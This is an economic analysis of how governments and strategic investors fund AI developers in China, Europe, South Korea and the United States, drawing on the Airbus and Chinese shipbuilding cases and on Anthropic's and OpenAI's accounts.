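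The fund has a purpose beyond its return because its capital comes from the chip fund. DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies improve their products for running large models, and V4 runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Supporting DeepSeek may create demand for the chips that the parent fund has spent a decade trying to develop, much as Nvidia's investments in developers can help it sell chips.

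This purpose hasn't yet led the fund to pay for something that others would not. Private investors put far more into both rounds, so the persistence test has no result. The limit test also has no result. The fund took a smaller part in the first round than it had planned, but it had plenty of capital left, and Liang's wish to keep control explains this at least as well as caution about DeepSeek's prospects.

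Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, the city's main state investor, is a better test of local support. It manages 41 funds worth more than 300 billion yuan. It signed cooperation agreements with StepFun and MiniMax in October 2024 and later became a shareholder in StepFun. The price it paid isn't public, so we can't tell whether it overpaid. Tencent and the venture firm Qiming also invested in StepFun, as did manufacturers in 2026.

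StepFun hasn't yet needed a rescue, but Shanghai has given something close to one to Biren, a local AI chip designer. According to the city's financial authorities, government-backed investors helped Biren restructure its financing and attract capital, which let it keep up its research spending. One would expect a strategic owner to do this after private investors had become nervous. But the authorities had an interest in telling the story this way, and a chip designer may matter more to the city than StepFun, which is one of several model developers.

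In November 2026, the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation into Chen Jining, Shanghai's party chief, who had made AI central to the city's economic strategy. StepFun soon suspended its plan to list in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters. Regulators began to review technology investments linked to Chen, including those of the Shanghai Future Industries Fund. Reuters has not established wrongdoing by StepFun or the other companies it named.

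StepFun's sales and models were no worse after the announcement than before. An investor that needs a return might still have hesitated, since an investigation could reveal problems or delay a sale. But the episode fits strategic capital well, because a company that had gained from official favour lost access to the stock market when its patron fell. The more than 20 billion yuan StepFun raised earlier in the year would cover Zhipu's 2025 research spending six times over, so it can probably wait for a while. If it then falls behind, Shanghai's response will show whether the city's support for developers depended on Chen.

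### Why cities back their own developers

City officials gain from having a successful developer in their own city. The company brings jobs, tax revenue and publicity, and officials compete for promotion partly on their local record. Chen was widely seen as a contender for the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body. Beijing's government makes similar use of Zhipu. In *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), the municipal government said the company's listing put the city at the forefront of the global race. China would have gained just as much if Zhipu had been a Shanghai company, but Beijing's officials could not have claimed the listing as a local success.

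In the exit condition, a city's *B* includes benefits that the country as a whole would not count. Suppose two cities each have a developer that costs 10 billion yuan a year and has a financial value of 7 billion. Each city would pay up to 4 billion to keep its own, so both developers stay, because 7 + 4 is more than 10. The central government would also pay 4 billion for one domestic developer, but perhaps only 1 billion for a second that does much the same. It would fund one and let the other close.

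The central government could overrule the cities, but it has organised its own funds partly by region. The national venture capital guidance fund has separate regional funds for the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta, which includes Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area in the south. Their managers will look for companies in their own region, and several regions may support the same kind of firm.

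This could produce many more AI companies without producing many more frontier developers. A company that makes medical software or factory robots can bring a city most of the jobs and publicity that a frontier developer would, at a much lower cost. Shanghai and Beijing can each afford to help a model developer, but a poorer city will probably settle for a smaller AI company. StepFun is the only one of the five developers in the table with local money in a leading role, and its later investors were mostly manufacturers. It also isn't clear that StepFun is at the frontier. One of its models was among the three most used on an AI agent platform in early 2026, but a cheap, fast model can be popular there without being one of the most capable.

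### Developers that left, and the campaign against overcapacity

Public money hasn't kept every Chinese developer at the frontier. In 2024 the Chinese press called six start-ups the "six tigers": Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. By the following year, Baichuan and 01.AI had left the frontier. Baichuan had raised 5 billion yuan in 2024 from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and state-backed funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, but it later narrowed its work to medicine. 01.AI stopped training the largest models in early 2025 and turned to business applications. Its backers were mainly private, so its case is weak evidence of the limits of state support.

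Baichuan gave up the frontier AI race even though funds from three of China's richest cities owned shares in it. None of those cities needed Baichuan in particular, since Beijing had Zhipu and Moonshot, and Shanghai had StepFun and MiniMax. A state shareholder with a small stake may accept its loss like any other investor, particularly when another city would get the credit for a rescue.

Price competition makes such exits more likely. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* describes a chart of what some call the "DeepSeek death zone", where developers struggle to survive because they neither beat DeepSeek's performance nor undercut its prices. When DeepSeek released a new low-cost model in September 2026, shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell. State investors that buy into DeepSeek may weaken developers that other parts of the state support.

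Beijing has been trying to stop this sort of price war in other industries. Its campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that nobody gains from it, has focused on products such as solar panels, batteries and electric cars, where local governments helped build far too many factories. In July 2025 Xi Jinping questioned whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. A month later the state planning agency warned against disorderly competition and herd investment in AI.

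The warnings have had little visible effect on AI model developers. There is no public sign that Beijing has ordered any of them to merge, close or raise prices. In 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% discount on one of its main models permanent, and soon after, the national AI fund bought shares in the company. The Shanghai exchange made it easier for developers with little revenue to raise money. Listing approvals for technology companies slowed late in the year, but analysts linked this to the Chen investigation and to rules on companies registered abroad, not to a surplus of developers.

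Xi's question may have more influence on data centres than on model developers. Data centres resemble the factories in those other industries, because a province can build one without any AI expertise and then fail to find customers for it. There are few model developers, and the government treats them as rivals to American companies. It has less reason to reduce their number while the leading Chinese models are still catching up.

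### Chips and money

American export controls limit the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers may lack chips more than money. An analyst at the consultancy Ankura told Reuters in June 2026 that DeepSeek had no reason to match its American rivals' computing budgets, because it couldn't buy the same hardware. In 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax raised the prices they charge software developers because demand was strong and computing capacity was short, according to Caixin Global (2026).

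By October, the scarcity of chips had increased DeepSeek's need for money. While it was raising its second round, the price in China of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most other countries. This was one reason DeepSeek doubled the size of the round. If it spent all 105.5 billion yuan on these servers, it would get about 44,000 chips, compared with about 220,000 at a fifth of the price.

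Money still helps a Chinese developer get chips, but much of the benefit goes to whoever sells them. If the number of chips entering China is fixed, one city's support for a developer can also leave fewer chips for developers elsewhere. Suppose there are enough chips for four developers to train leading models, and local governments support six. Two may fall behind, as they would have without support, or all six may get too few chips to train a leading model. In the second case, public money would reduce the number of Chinese developers competing at the frontier, even though it kept more companies in business.

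The supply of chips isn't completely fixed. Developers can use Chinese chips or rent computers abroad, and high prices attract smugglers. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. Whether or not that is true, K3 came close to the American leaders with far less money, so a shortage of chips doesn't rule out a place at the frontier. The shortage makes efficient training more valuable, and efficient developers usually have little trouble finding private investors.

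The objection is therefore strong against funds that only give developers more cash, but weaker against the chip fund. If the 344 billion yuan in its third phase leads to more and better Chinese chips, every Chinese developer will find it easier to keep competing, including those that have never taken state money. DeepSeek's new investors include the state-owned chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, which would both benefit if that happened. The chip fund has backed some successful companies, but it has also had notable failures and corruption scandals, and money can't quickly replace the foreign manufacturing equipment that export controls keep out.

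## National champions in Europe, South Korea and the United States

China has several developers at or near the frontier, so its government doesn't have to save any particular one. A government with only one candidate, as France has with Mistral, has more to lose if that company fails and may find it harder to stop funding it. South Korea has tried to avoid this problem by making several companies compete for its support.

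### Mistral's investors

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and two former Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The company lets customers download its models and run them on their own servers. Its finance chief told Reuters that it was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026 (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was about 17 times that amount.

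Mistral has raised money quickly by European standards. Its law firm, Orrick (2026), advised it on a first round of €105 million in June 2023. Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in September 2025, and €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion a year later.

Mistral's 2025 round depended heavily on one strategic investor, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that ASML paid €1.3 billion for 11% of Mistral. (The title gives the 2026 valuation in Singapore dollars; it was about US$24 billion.) Several venture firms and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, also bought shares, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). Together they supplied only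 about €400 million. Without ASML, Mistral might have had to raise much less or accept a lower price.

ASML also uses Mistral's models, and its chief executive said he wanted to spread AI throughout the company, but ASML could have bought the models without buying shares. The shares have risen in value, and at the price investors paid in 2026, ASML's original stake was worth about €2 billion.

The 2026 round had broader support. Samsung led it with the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up the fund, which has roughly €5 billion, so that large technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the other investors, along with BlackRock funds and the private equity firm Advent. It is unclear how much of the €3 billion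 came from public investors, but the private firms accepted the same valuation.

That valuation was about 24 times the revenue Mistral expected to reach by the end of the year. When Anthropic listed in November, its valuation was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic is much larger and had been growing extremely fast, so investors paid a generous price for Mistral. Their reason may have been purely financial. If European banks and ministries will pay extra for a supplier outside American control, Mistral's nationality raises its expected profits, and even an investor with no interest in European independence should pay more for its shares.

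Public contracts can support Mistral in the same way. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets its departments use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Such a contract is a subsidy rather than ordinary revenue if the ministry would otherwise have bought something better or cheaper. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it would have, so they may underestimate a government's support for its champion if they look only at its shareholding.

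Public investors haven't yet had to keep funding national champions without private investors. If they did, the Scaleup Europe Fund couldn't fund Mistral alone for long. The fund's entire €5 billion would pay for about 15% of a one-gigawatt data centre at Epoch AI's estimate of the cost, and it has other companies to support.

### Is Mistral at the frontier?

Mistral would count as a frontier developer only if its latest large model, Mistral Large 4, matched the best models of late 2025.

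Mistral's earlier record makes this doubtful. Companies usually choose comparisons that flatter them, and when Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025, it compared the model mainly with two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, and not with the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Mistral also puts less weight on having the most capable model in its sales pitch. It argues that organisations now mainly want to use AI without giving up control of the infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). It still plans to spend part of the new money on frontier research. Moonshot came close to the American leaders with K3 when its sales were well below $1 billion a year, so Mistral's size doesn't rule out doing the same. But Mistral is probably more than a year behind, which would make it a national champion but not a frontier developer. A strong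 independent result for Large 4 would change this judgement.

### The French campus

Mistral's best chance of catching up may come from Campus AI, a joint venture with MGX, Bpifrance and Nvidia. The partners announced it in May 2025, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). Their first site, at Fouju near Paris, is due to reach 1.4 gigawatts. In June 2026 they said they would choose a second site and raised their target across France to 3 gigawatts.

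Most of that capacity is years away. RTE, the French grid operator, agreed to supply Fouju with 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). President Macron said MGX would invest €7.5 billion in the expansion, enough for only about a quarter of a gigawatt at Epoch AI's cost estimate. Lenders and customers will have to pay for most of the rest.

Bpifrance says the expansion will guarantee Mistral priority access to computing power, according to ChannelNews' *Campus AI double son objectif de capacité en France à 3 GW*. Mistral has secured 96 megawatts, which should be available in early 2028, and could increase this to 200. It will use the capacity to train models and serve customers.

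Priority access puts Mistral ahead of other customers when computing power is scarce, but Mistral still has to pay for it. An owner would need to charge roughly $9.5 billion a year per gigawatt to earn a 10% return. At that rate, 96 megawatts would cost about $0.9 billion a year, nearly all the annual revenue Mistral expects to reach by the end of 2026. Its sales would have to grow roughly tenfold from that level just to cover the rent on the gigawatt it wants by 2030, according to Alliancy's *Campus AI prépare jusqu’à 3 GW de capacité de calcul*.

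WAM's *MGX, strategic partners to expand Campus AI in France with second site* (2026) calls Mistral the venture's "anchor French AI champion", but its president also describes the campus as an open platform. If Mistral failed, MGX and Nvidia could look for other tenants, but France would have no other developer of the same standing. Bpifrance therefore has the strongest reason to rescue Mistral, perhaps by persuading the other partners to accept a lower rent.

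### The EU's gigafactories

The European Union is putting most of its planned AI money into shared computing capacity. In July 2026 EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, invited companies to bid to build up to seven *AI gigafactories*, large data centres for training and running AI models.

The EU's plan to build AI gigafactories has a headline figure of €30 billion. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that up to €10 billion would come from the EU and national governments, and that the Commission expects at least €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm commitment much lower, at around €1 billion of EU money, which member states are expected to match. The rest depends on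 an EU budget that governments have yet to agree.

The programme's funding limits explain the difference between the two figures. The chip numbers in the table come from legally non-binding slides on the Polish government's website, gov.pl.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum AI chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum AI chips, full scale | 75,000 | 100,000 |
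| EU money per project, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |

If all seven projects received the maximum, the EU would pay €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. National governments would match both amounts, bringing the total to €10 billion. The existing commitments therefore cover the first phase, but the second, which provides most of the chips, depends on future budgets.

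Public bodies will pay by buying computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes them as an "anchor customer", whose promised purchases should help the builders borrow. According to the Polish slides, payments begin only once EuroHPC has accepted the first working installation. A consortium that fails to finish its data centre would receive none of these payments, so its own investors and lenders carry the construction risk.

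Three weeks before the first deadline of 12 November, no country's consortium had submitted a bid, according to sources cited in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders often wait until the last moment. EuroHPC extended the deadline to 3 December. In early November it gave bidders for medium sites until February 2027, because some governments needed more time to approve their budgets, but kept the December date for large sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

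At least two groups plan to compete. The Spanish group consists of the national and Catalan governments, Santander, Telefónica, the builder ACS and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Nokia, Telia and three smaller companies want to build a site in the Nordic and Baltic region, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026).

The gigafactories are meant to serve universities, public administrations, start-ups and established companies. EuroHPC also lists training frontier models as a use, so Mistral could benefit. But Mistral would have to share the computing time bought with public money with many other users. The programme also spreads its sites over at least seven countries, whereas a developer training a leading model would rather have most of the chips in one place. Governments that pay for a site will want it on their own territory, much as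 Chinese cities prefer local companies.

The programme could help Europe's AI companies without keeping any of them at the frontier. A hospital software firm might need a few hundred chips for a month to adapt an existing model, and a gigafactory could serve hundreds of such firms with the computing time one developer would use for a large training run.

### Aleph Alpha gives up

Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known AI developer, stopped competing to build leading models despite rich backers and political support. The company, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, announced in November 2023 that it had raised more than $500 million from a group that included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Germany's economy minister welcomed the deal as good for European independence.

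Much less of this money bought shares than the announcement implied. German newspapers later reported that only a little over €100 million was equity, and that most of the rest was research funding and promised orders. Research funding and orders can help a developer, but they leave it less free to buy chips for a new model than cash from shareholders would.

In September 2024 Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough to sustain a business. The company remained in business but stopped competing to build frontier models, turning instead to software that helps companies and public authorities use AI, including models made by others.

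Aleph Alpha's main backers could have afforded to keep funding its large models. The Schwarz Group alone had annual sales of more than €150 billion. But the backers apparently preferred a German company that could install and adapt AI safely to one that spent heavily on models of its own. By then Meta was giving away models that had cost far more to train than Aleph Alpha could spend, so German customers could get much of what they wanted by running an American model with German software on their own computers.

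Berlin's response also shows that political praise is a poor measure of strategic value. A government may welcome a national champion while private companies fund it, yet decline to take over the funding when those companies lose interest. Germany had an easier choice than France would have today, because Mistral was still competing and could also supply German customers.

### South Korea's elimination contest

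South Korea planned to fund several developers and drop them one by one. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by the internet company Naver, the telecoms operator SK Telecom, LG's research arm, the AI subsidiary of the games company NCSoft, and the start-up Upstage. The government offered them computing power, data and help with recruiting researchers. It wanted a Korean model that performed at least 95% as well as the leading foreign ones.

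The ministry planned to assess the teams about every six months and eliminate one each time until two remained. In the first assessment, test results counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25. The teams also had to show that they had developed their models independently.

The ministry announced the results in January 2026. LG's team came top, and SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced. The ministry had planned to eliminate one team but eliminated two. NCSoft's subsidiary fell short on overall score. Naver, one of the most prominent companies in the contest, was eliminated because its model used an image-processing component that Alibaba had already trained.

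An ordinary investor would hardly have punished Naver for reusing a good, free component, which saves money and frees engineers for other work. South Korea objected because it was paying for the ability to build a model without foreign help, so its discipline protected the project's strategic value more than its financial prospects.

The contest eases the refinancing problem that Dewatripont and Maskin described, because the Korean ministry can stop funding a weak team and still have others. The ministry also announced the eliminations in advance, so it would lose credibility if it kept every team.

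The threat of elimination weakens as the contest goes on. With five teams, losing one matters little to the government. Once only two are left, eliminating either would leave a single champion, which the government wanted to avoid. The ministry had already shown some reluctance to narrow the field. After the first round it opened a new place, which the start-up Motif Technologies won in February. This may have been sensible, since a new entrant keeps pressure on the others, but the government could also reopen the contest to save a favourite.

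Elimination doesn't necessarily end a developer's work. Naver and NCSoft lose only the government's help and can continue with profits from their other businesses. That makes it politically easier to drop them than to drop a start-up that has no other income and would have to close.

The programme's budget, reportedly about 530 billion won (under $400 million), is also too small to put a team among the leaders. Anthropic spent more than twenty times that amount on compute in the first half of 2026. A team that reached 95% of a leader's score on a test could still be more than a year behind, because a few points near the top can represent a lot of progress.

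### Would Washington rescue OpenAI?

The United States has enough AI developers that it could lose one and still lead. But the government might rescue a large one to protect its lenders and suppliers. Lenders who expect a rescue would charge that developer lower interest rates long before the government paid anything.

This possibility became a public dispute in November 2025. At a Wall Street Journal conference, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was looking for financing from banks, private equity and perhaps government, and spoke of a federal "backstop" or guarantee. With such a guarantee, the government would repay lenders if the borrower couldn't. Cutting the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9% to 5% would save the borrower $4 billion a year. Taxpayers would bear the risk, but the subsidy wouldn't appear as a payment to the company.

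Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for companies' bad decisions. He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. In October it had also asked the government to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres and servers. A tax credit open to every company would also lower building costs for OpenAI's rivals, so it is much less like a rescue than a guarantee for one borrower.

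Sacks's refusal is more believable because he had a good reason for it. If the government only wants the country to have frontier AI, saving the fifth developer wastes money. But governments sometimes break such promises when one company's failure threatens others. In September 2008, American authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, then rescued the insurer AIG the next day because they feared AIG's collapse would bring down other companies.

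OpenAI's failure could hurt chipmakers, data-centre owners and the banks that lent to them. A government worried about this could support the lenders or help another company take over the data centres. Either step would limit the damage without keeping OpenAI at the frontier. Lenders might therefore be right to expect a rescue, but it would not extend to OpenAI's shareholders and researchers.

In late 2026, investors didn't seem to be counting on a US government rescue. Lenders would have accepted a much lower yield from CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, if they had been confident that the government would repay them. They may still have expected it to rescue a larger or more important company.

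A government stake would be another form of support. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already awarded as grants. The government has several obvious replacements for OpenAI, but it had none for Intel, the only American company with a realistic chance of making the most advanced chips at home.

Even a small government stake in an AI developer could soften the company's budget constraint. The government wouldn't be obliged to cover the company's future losses, but a bankruptcy would embarrass the officials who bought the shares, so lenders might expect more government money to follow.

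### What a champion is worth

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to disable access to its most advanced models for all foreign nationals, citing national security. The order gave supporters of national champions a good example, since a European company that had built its products on those models could lose them even if it had kept to its contract and paid on time. Mistral's finance chief, who has a commercial interest in the argument, told Reuters that Europe needs its own provider because politics can interfere with access.

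Buying from several American developers wouldn't protect Europe if Washington restricted every American model at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete on price, but they all have to obey the same government. A domestic developer would give customers an alternative and may make Washington less inclined to impose such restrictions. It could also help European officials in a trade dispute, because they could threaten to buy elsewhere.

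The opposing case is that a country can get adequate protection for much less than it costs to compete at the frontier. Its companies can download open models and keep running them even if the developer later withdraws them. Most office work, translation and customer service don't need the best model. Aleph Alpha's customers, for example, could manage with its software and another developer's model.

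The better the alternatives to a national champion, such as open models, the less the champion is worth as insurance. Suppose losing access to foreign AI would cost a country €100 billion, and there is a 2% chance of this each year. The expected loss is €2 billion a year, so a champion that prevented it entirely would be worth up to that much a year. If open models would already prevent 80% of the damage, the champion would be worth only €400 million a year. That might pay for a modest developer but not for one that competes with Anthropic.

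Open models aren't a perfect substitute for a national champion. Their developers might stop releasing new ones, and many of the best come from China, which some governments consider no more reliable than the United States. Relying on an older model would also be a serious handicap in computer security if attackers had a much better one. The case for a champion is therefore stronger when the gap between the newest models and the best open ones is wider.

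Even with a national champion, Europe depends on American hardware. Nvidia is a partner in Campus AI, and the Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to obtain chips for the gigafactories. Depending on American chips is less risky than depending on American models, because chips already in a French data centre would keep working after an export ban, whereas an American company can switch off access to its model immediately. But Mistral would fall behind within a few years if it couldn't buy new chips.

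Supporting one company also gives a government a reason to regulate it lightly, because officials who present a company as the country's future in AI will find it awkward to restrict what it sells. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, while Mistral and Aleph Alpha were lobbying against strict requirements. The governments had other reasons, including doubts about regulating a technology instead of its uses, so the companies' influence is hard to isolate.

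Much of a national champion's insurance value doesn't depend on being at the frontier. A developer two years behind could maintain a secure model for ministries, adapt open models to local languages and train engineers who could do more in an emergency. France may therefore have good reasons to keep funding Mistral even if it never catches up with the leaders, though this wouldn't add a frontier developer.

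## Which developers would leave if all money had to earn a return

No strategic owner has clearly kept a frontier developer going after ordinary investors gave up on it, mainly because ordinary investors have kept funding these companies. Identifying the developers that would leave therefore means estimating what would happen if every investor cared only about financial return. Trade lawyers have attempted something similar for aircraft, and economists for ships, with far more evidence than anyone has about AI.

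### Removing the motive

The exit condition sets *B*, the strategic value, to zero for every investor and changes nothing else. Developers keep their staff, chips, cash and customers. Google could still buy Anthropic shares, but only if it expected the shares to earn a return without counting its profit on the computing power it sells to Anthropic.

The result depends on when the change happens. If it happened now, Anthropic would keep the roughly $41 billion that Amazon and Google have already invested. If it had happened in 2023, Anthropic would have had to find that money elsewhere while it was a much riskier company. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* puts the company's revenue at $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, when its operating loss was $2.98 billion. It lost another $8.06 billion in 2025. Private investors might have covered those losses, but they seem much more likely to cover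 today's.

For anyone deciding what to do about strategic money now, the useful question is which developers would leave within about two years if all money had to earn a return from November 2026. It also matters which would have left if the same rule had applied in the past, because the answer shows how much a company that looks independent may owe its position to earlier help. The dispute over Airbus depended on both questions.

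### Airbus and its state loans

France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom lent Airbus money to develop its aircraft, and the United States challenged this support at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in case DS316. The complaint alleged more than 300 separate subsidies over almost forty years (Lester, 2011, *The WTO EC*). The most important was launch aid, which Japan's trade ministry, METI (2012), describes as low-interest loans that Airbus did not have to repay if sales of the aircraft fell short of a set number.

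Such a loan can be worth a lot to a company with a risky project. Suppose a government lends $3 billion at 4% a year, to be repaid after ten years only if the aircraft sells well. The chance of that is 60%. The government gets back $4.4 billion if the aircraft succeeds and nothing if it fails. A lender that needed an average return of 8% a year would have to demand $10.8 billion on success to make up for the risk of getting nothing.

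The WTO panel found that the loans had been fundamental to Airbus's ability to launch each of its aircraft when it did and in the same form, and the Appellate Body agreed, according to a statement by the United States (2011). The United States was the complainant, but its statement quotes the ruling that Airbus could not have launched the A380 in 2000 "relying exclusively on market financing". The Appellate Body also rejected the European Union's argument that, without the loans, Airbus could still have launched an aircraft like the A320 in 1987 and one like the A330 in 1991.

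The loans also had an indirect benefit, because each aircraft left Airbus with engineers, factories and customers that helped it build the next. According to 50skyshades' *WTO EU failed to comply with Airbus subsidy remedies*, a later panel agreed with the United States that Airbus could not have brought the A350 to market without the earlier launch aid. Similarly, the money Anthropic got from Amazon and Google when it had hardly any revenue may account for some of its revenue today.

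By 2019 the European Union claimed that the loans no longer had any effect, because Airbus would have launched the A380 and A350 without them, only later. USTR's *U.S. Written Submission* (2019) disputed both this claim and the later launch dates. Delay matters even more in AI. An aircraft can sell for decades, so a manufacturer that is three years late may lose only part of its market, while a developer that releases the same model more than a year late is no longer at the frontier.

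Airbus needed the loans, but they may not have increased the number of aircraft manufacturers. McDonnell Douglas, an American company that had lost sales to Airbus, merged with Boeing in 1997. Without the loans, there might also be two large manufacturers today, both American.

### Chinese shipyards

In the 2000s China set out to become the world's largest shipbuilder. Its governments gave new shipyards cheap land and easier licences, and also subsidised production and investment, but outsiders could not observe the full cost. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019), in *China's Industrial Policy*, inferred the subsidies from how shipyards behaved.

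They built a model in which each yard decides whether to enter the industry, how many ships to build, whether to expand and when to leave, and fitted it to data on shipyards around the world. If more yards opened in China than their expected profits could explain, they attributed the difference to subsidies that made entry cheaper. They could then simulate the same years without the subsidies.

With subsidies, 143 Chinese shipyards entered the market between 2006 and 2013, compared with the 64 that the model predicted would have entered without them. Together, the subsidies raised Chinese investment in shipbuilding by 140% and the country's share of the world market by more than 40%, though about 70% of the extra output displaced production at other countries' yards.

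Entry subsidies did the worst because they attracted small, inefficient shipyards and left the industry with more idle capacity. Subsidies for production and investment worked better because large, efficient yards could use them most. This supports the suspicion that Chinese cities can produce many more AI companies without producing many more frontier developers, since firms that need help to enter tend to be weaker.

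A statistical model of this kind needs many firms, so that one founder's stubbornness or one official's favour doesn't decide the result. Frontier AI has perhaps eight firms and only a few years of accounts, so each company has to be judged separately. The evidence is best for the two leaders.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU. Hindustan Times reports that it made an operating loss of $693 million without the adjustments, so the adjusted figure leaves out about $2.3 billion of costs. Companies usually leave out the cost of shares they give to staff, which uses no cash but reduces the value of each existing share.

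The third quarter was much the same. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts the adjusted operating margin at about 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. The unadjusted loss came largely from $5 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic bought on short-term contracts, at a much higher price than it pays on long-term ones. It probably paid extra because it had more customers than it planned for.

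The company's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. MiniMax's accounts include a similar charge.

At the end of June, Anthropic also held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half and concludes that the company has spent very little of its investors' money.

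That is a fair account of the past, but Anthropic's bills are about to get much larger. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of its purchase commitments and leases fall due in the year to September 2027. Khaleej Times put annualized revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, enough to cover those bills but not staff and partners' fees as well. About half of the $900.9 billion total is due by 2030. After the first $70.7 billion, that leaves roughly $380 billion for the three or so years after September 2027, or more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic can fund itself if its sales keep growing, but would have to draw on its reserves if growth stopped.

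The November listing is good evidence that investors who need a return would provide more money. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion in early October, then $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Anthropic still sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its target. One investment firm, Altimeter, asked for $5 billion worth.

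Without the $41 billion from Amazon and Google and the $26 billion that its suppliers paid in November, Anthropic would still have about $170 billion after the listing, less whatever came from sovereign funds, if everything else had gone the same way. Cloud companies also bring in nearly half of its revenue by selling Claude through their marketplaces, but they charge a fee for this, so they would have good reason to continue without any strategic motive.

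### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. In the third quarter, its revenue grew by roughly 50% to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Including that pay, the loss was $13.5 billion.

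In October OpenAI told investors that its revenue had reached $50 billion a year and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers. The $50 billion figure replaces September reports that revenue was already close to $70 billion.

According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Anthropic's fees to partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Deducting that amount would cut its revenue by about a sixth but wouldn't change its profit or loss, because the company already treats the fees as a cost.

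At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI's adjusted losses come to about $44 billion a year, though the cash it uses could be higher or lower. Its autumn round, even at the maximum of $20 billion, would cover less than six months of those losses. The $122 billion round in March would cover nearly three years. But Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell to OpenAI, promised $80 billion in February. If that was part of the March round, the other investors provided enough for only about one year.

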